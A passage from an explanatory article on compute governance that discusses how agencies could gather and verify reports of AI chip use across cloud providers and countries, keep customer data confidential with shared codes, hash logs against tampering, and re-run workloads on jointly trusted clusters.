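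A government agency would be a more obvious choice, but in the United States the same Act restricts what providers may tell it about their customers. BIS might be able to demand reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if Congress keeps that power in force. Its strongest case would be for requesting site totals, such as installed chips and unexplained hours, because these do not describe any particular customer. Those totals would be enough to find the three remainders in the example, but to learn whether one customer accounted for all three, BIS would probably need customers' consent, the right legal order or a new exception from Congress.

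Other agencies could only partly check a custodian's report. The Energy Information Administration could add up its survey answers but not pass on a company's figures for enforcement. The European Commission could combine a developer's invoices, but it could not question the suppliers.

The problem is greater when the three sites are in Texas, Norway and Malaysia. No single government could require all three reports under its own law, unless it had power over the companies through their headquarters or chip supplies. Ansari points to the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree on common rules against money laundering and review how well each member applies them. A similar arrangement for compute would not need a formal treaty, but members would have to let company data be exchanged, and many might refuse.

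### What has to stay confidential

Baker and colleagues consider reports on chip ownership much less sensitive than reports on use, which in their scheme include model weights, training data and code. To add up chip-hours, a regulator needs to know the customer, the type and number of chips, the hours and the dates, but doesn't need the weights, data or code.

Even this information would be valuable to a spy or a competitor once it was collected in one place. Providers could keep the detailed logs themselves and report each large customer under a code that all providers shared. The agency would ask for a customer's name only if that customer's combined total crossed a threshold. The codes would offer limited protection to the largest developers, though, because few customers rent 200,000 chips and an informed reader could guess the name.

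The agency also needs some assurance that nobody will change the logs it leaves with the provider. The provider could send the agency a hash of each day's log, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, but changing a single entry would produce a different hash. If an investigator later asked for a log from March, the agency could use the hash to confirm that the provider had not rewritten the entries since sending it, but not that they were true in the first place.

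Re-running a workload requires much more access. Baker and colleagues propose using a small computing cluster that both the developer and the checker have inspected and secured. The developer would load the model, data and code, and the cluster would release only a short result, such as whether the re-run matched. Building a cluster that both sides trust is difficult, especially if they are rival governments.

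Checking a model in public use is also harder because repeating its work requires the prompts that people typed. Some AI companies promise business customers not to keep these prompts at all. The paper suggests storing them for only a few days, leaving large customers to keep their own copies, or having the checker choose a small sample from the hashes so that the company can delete the rest. Even a small sample kept for a few days may be unacceptable for a hospital that sends patient records to a model.
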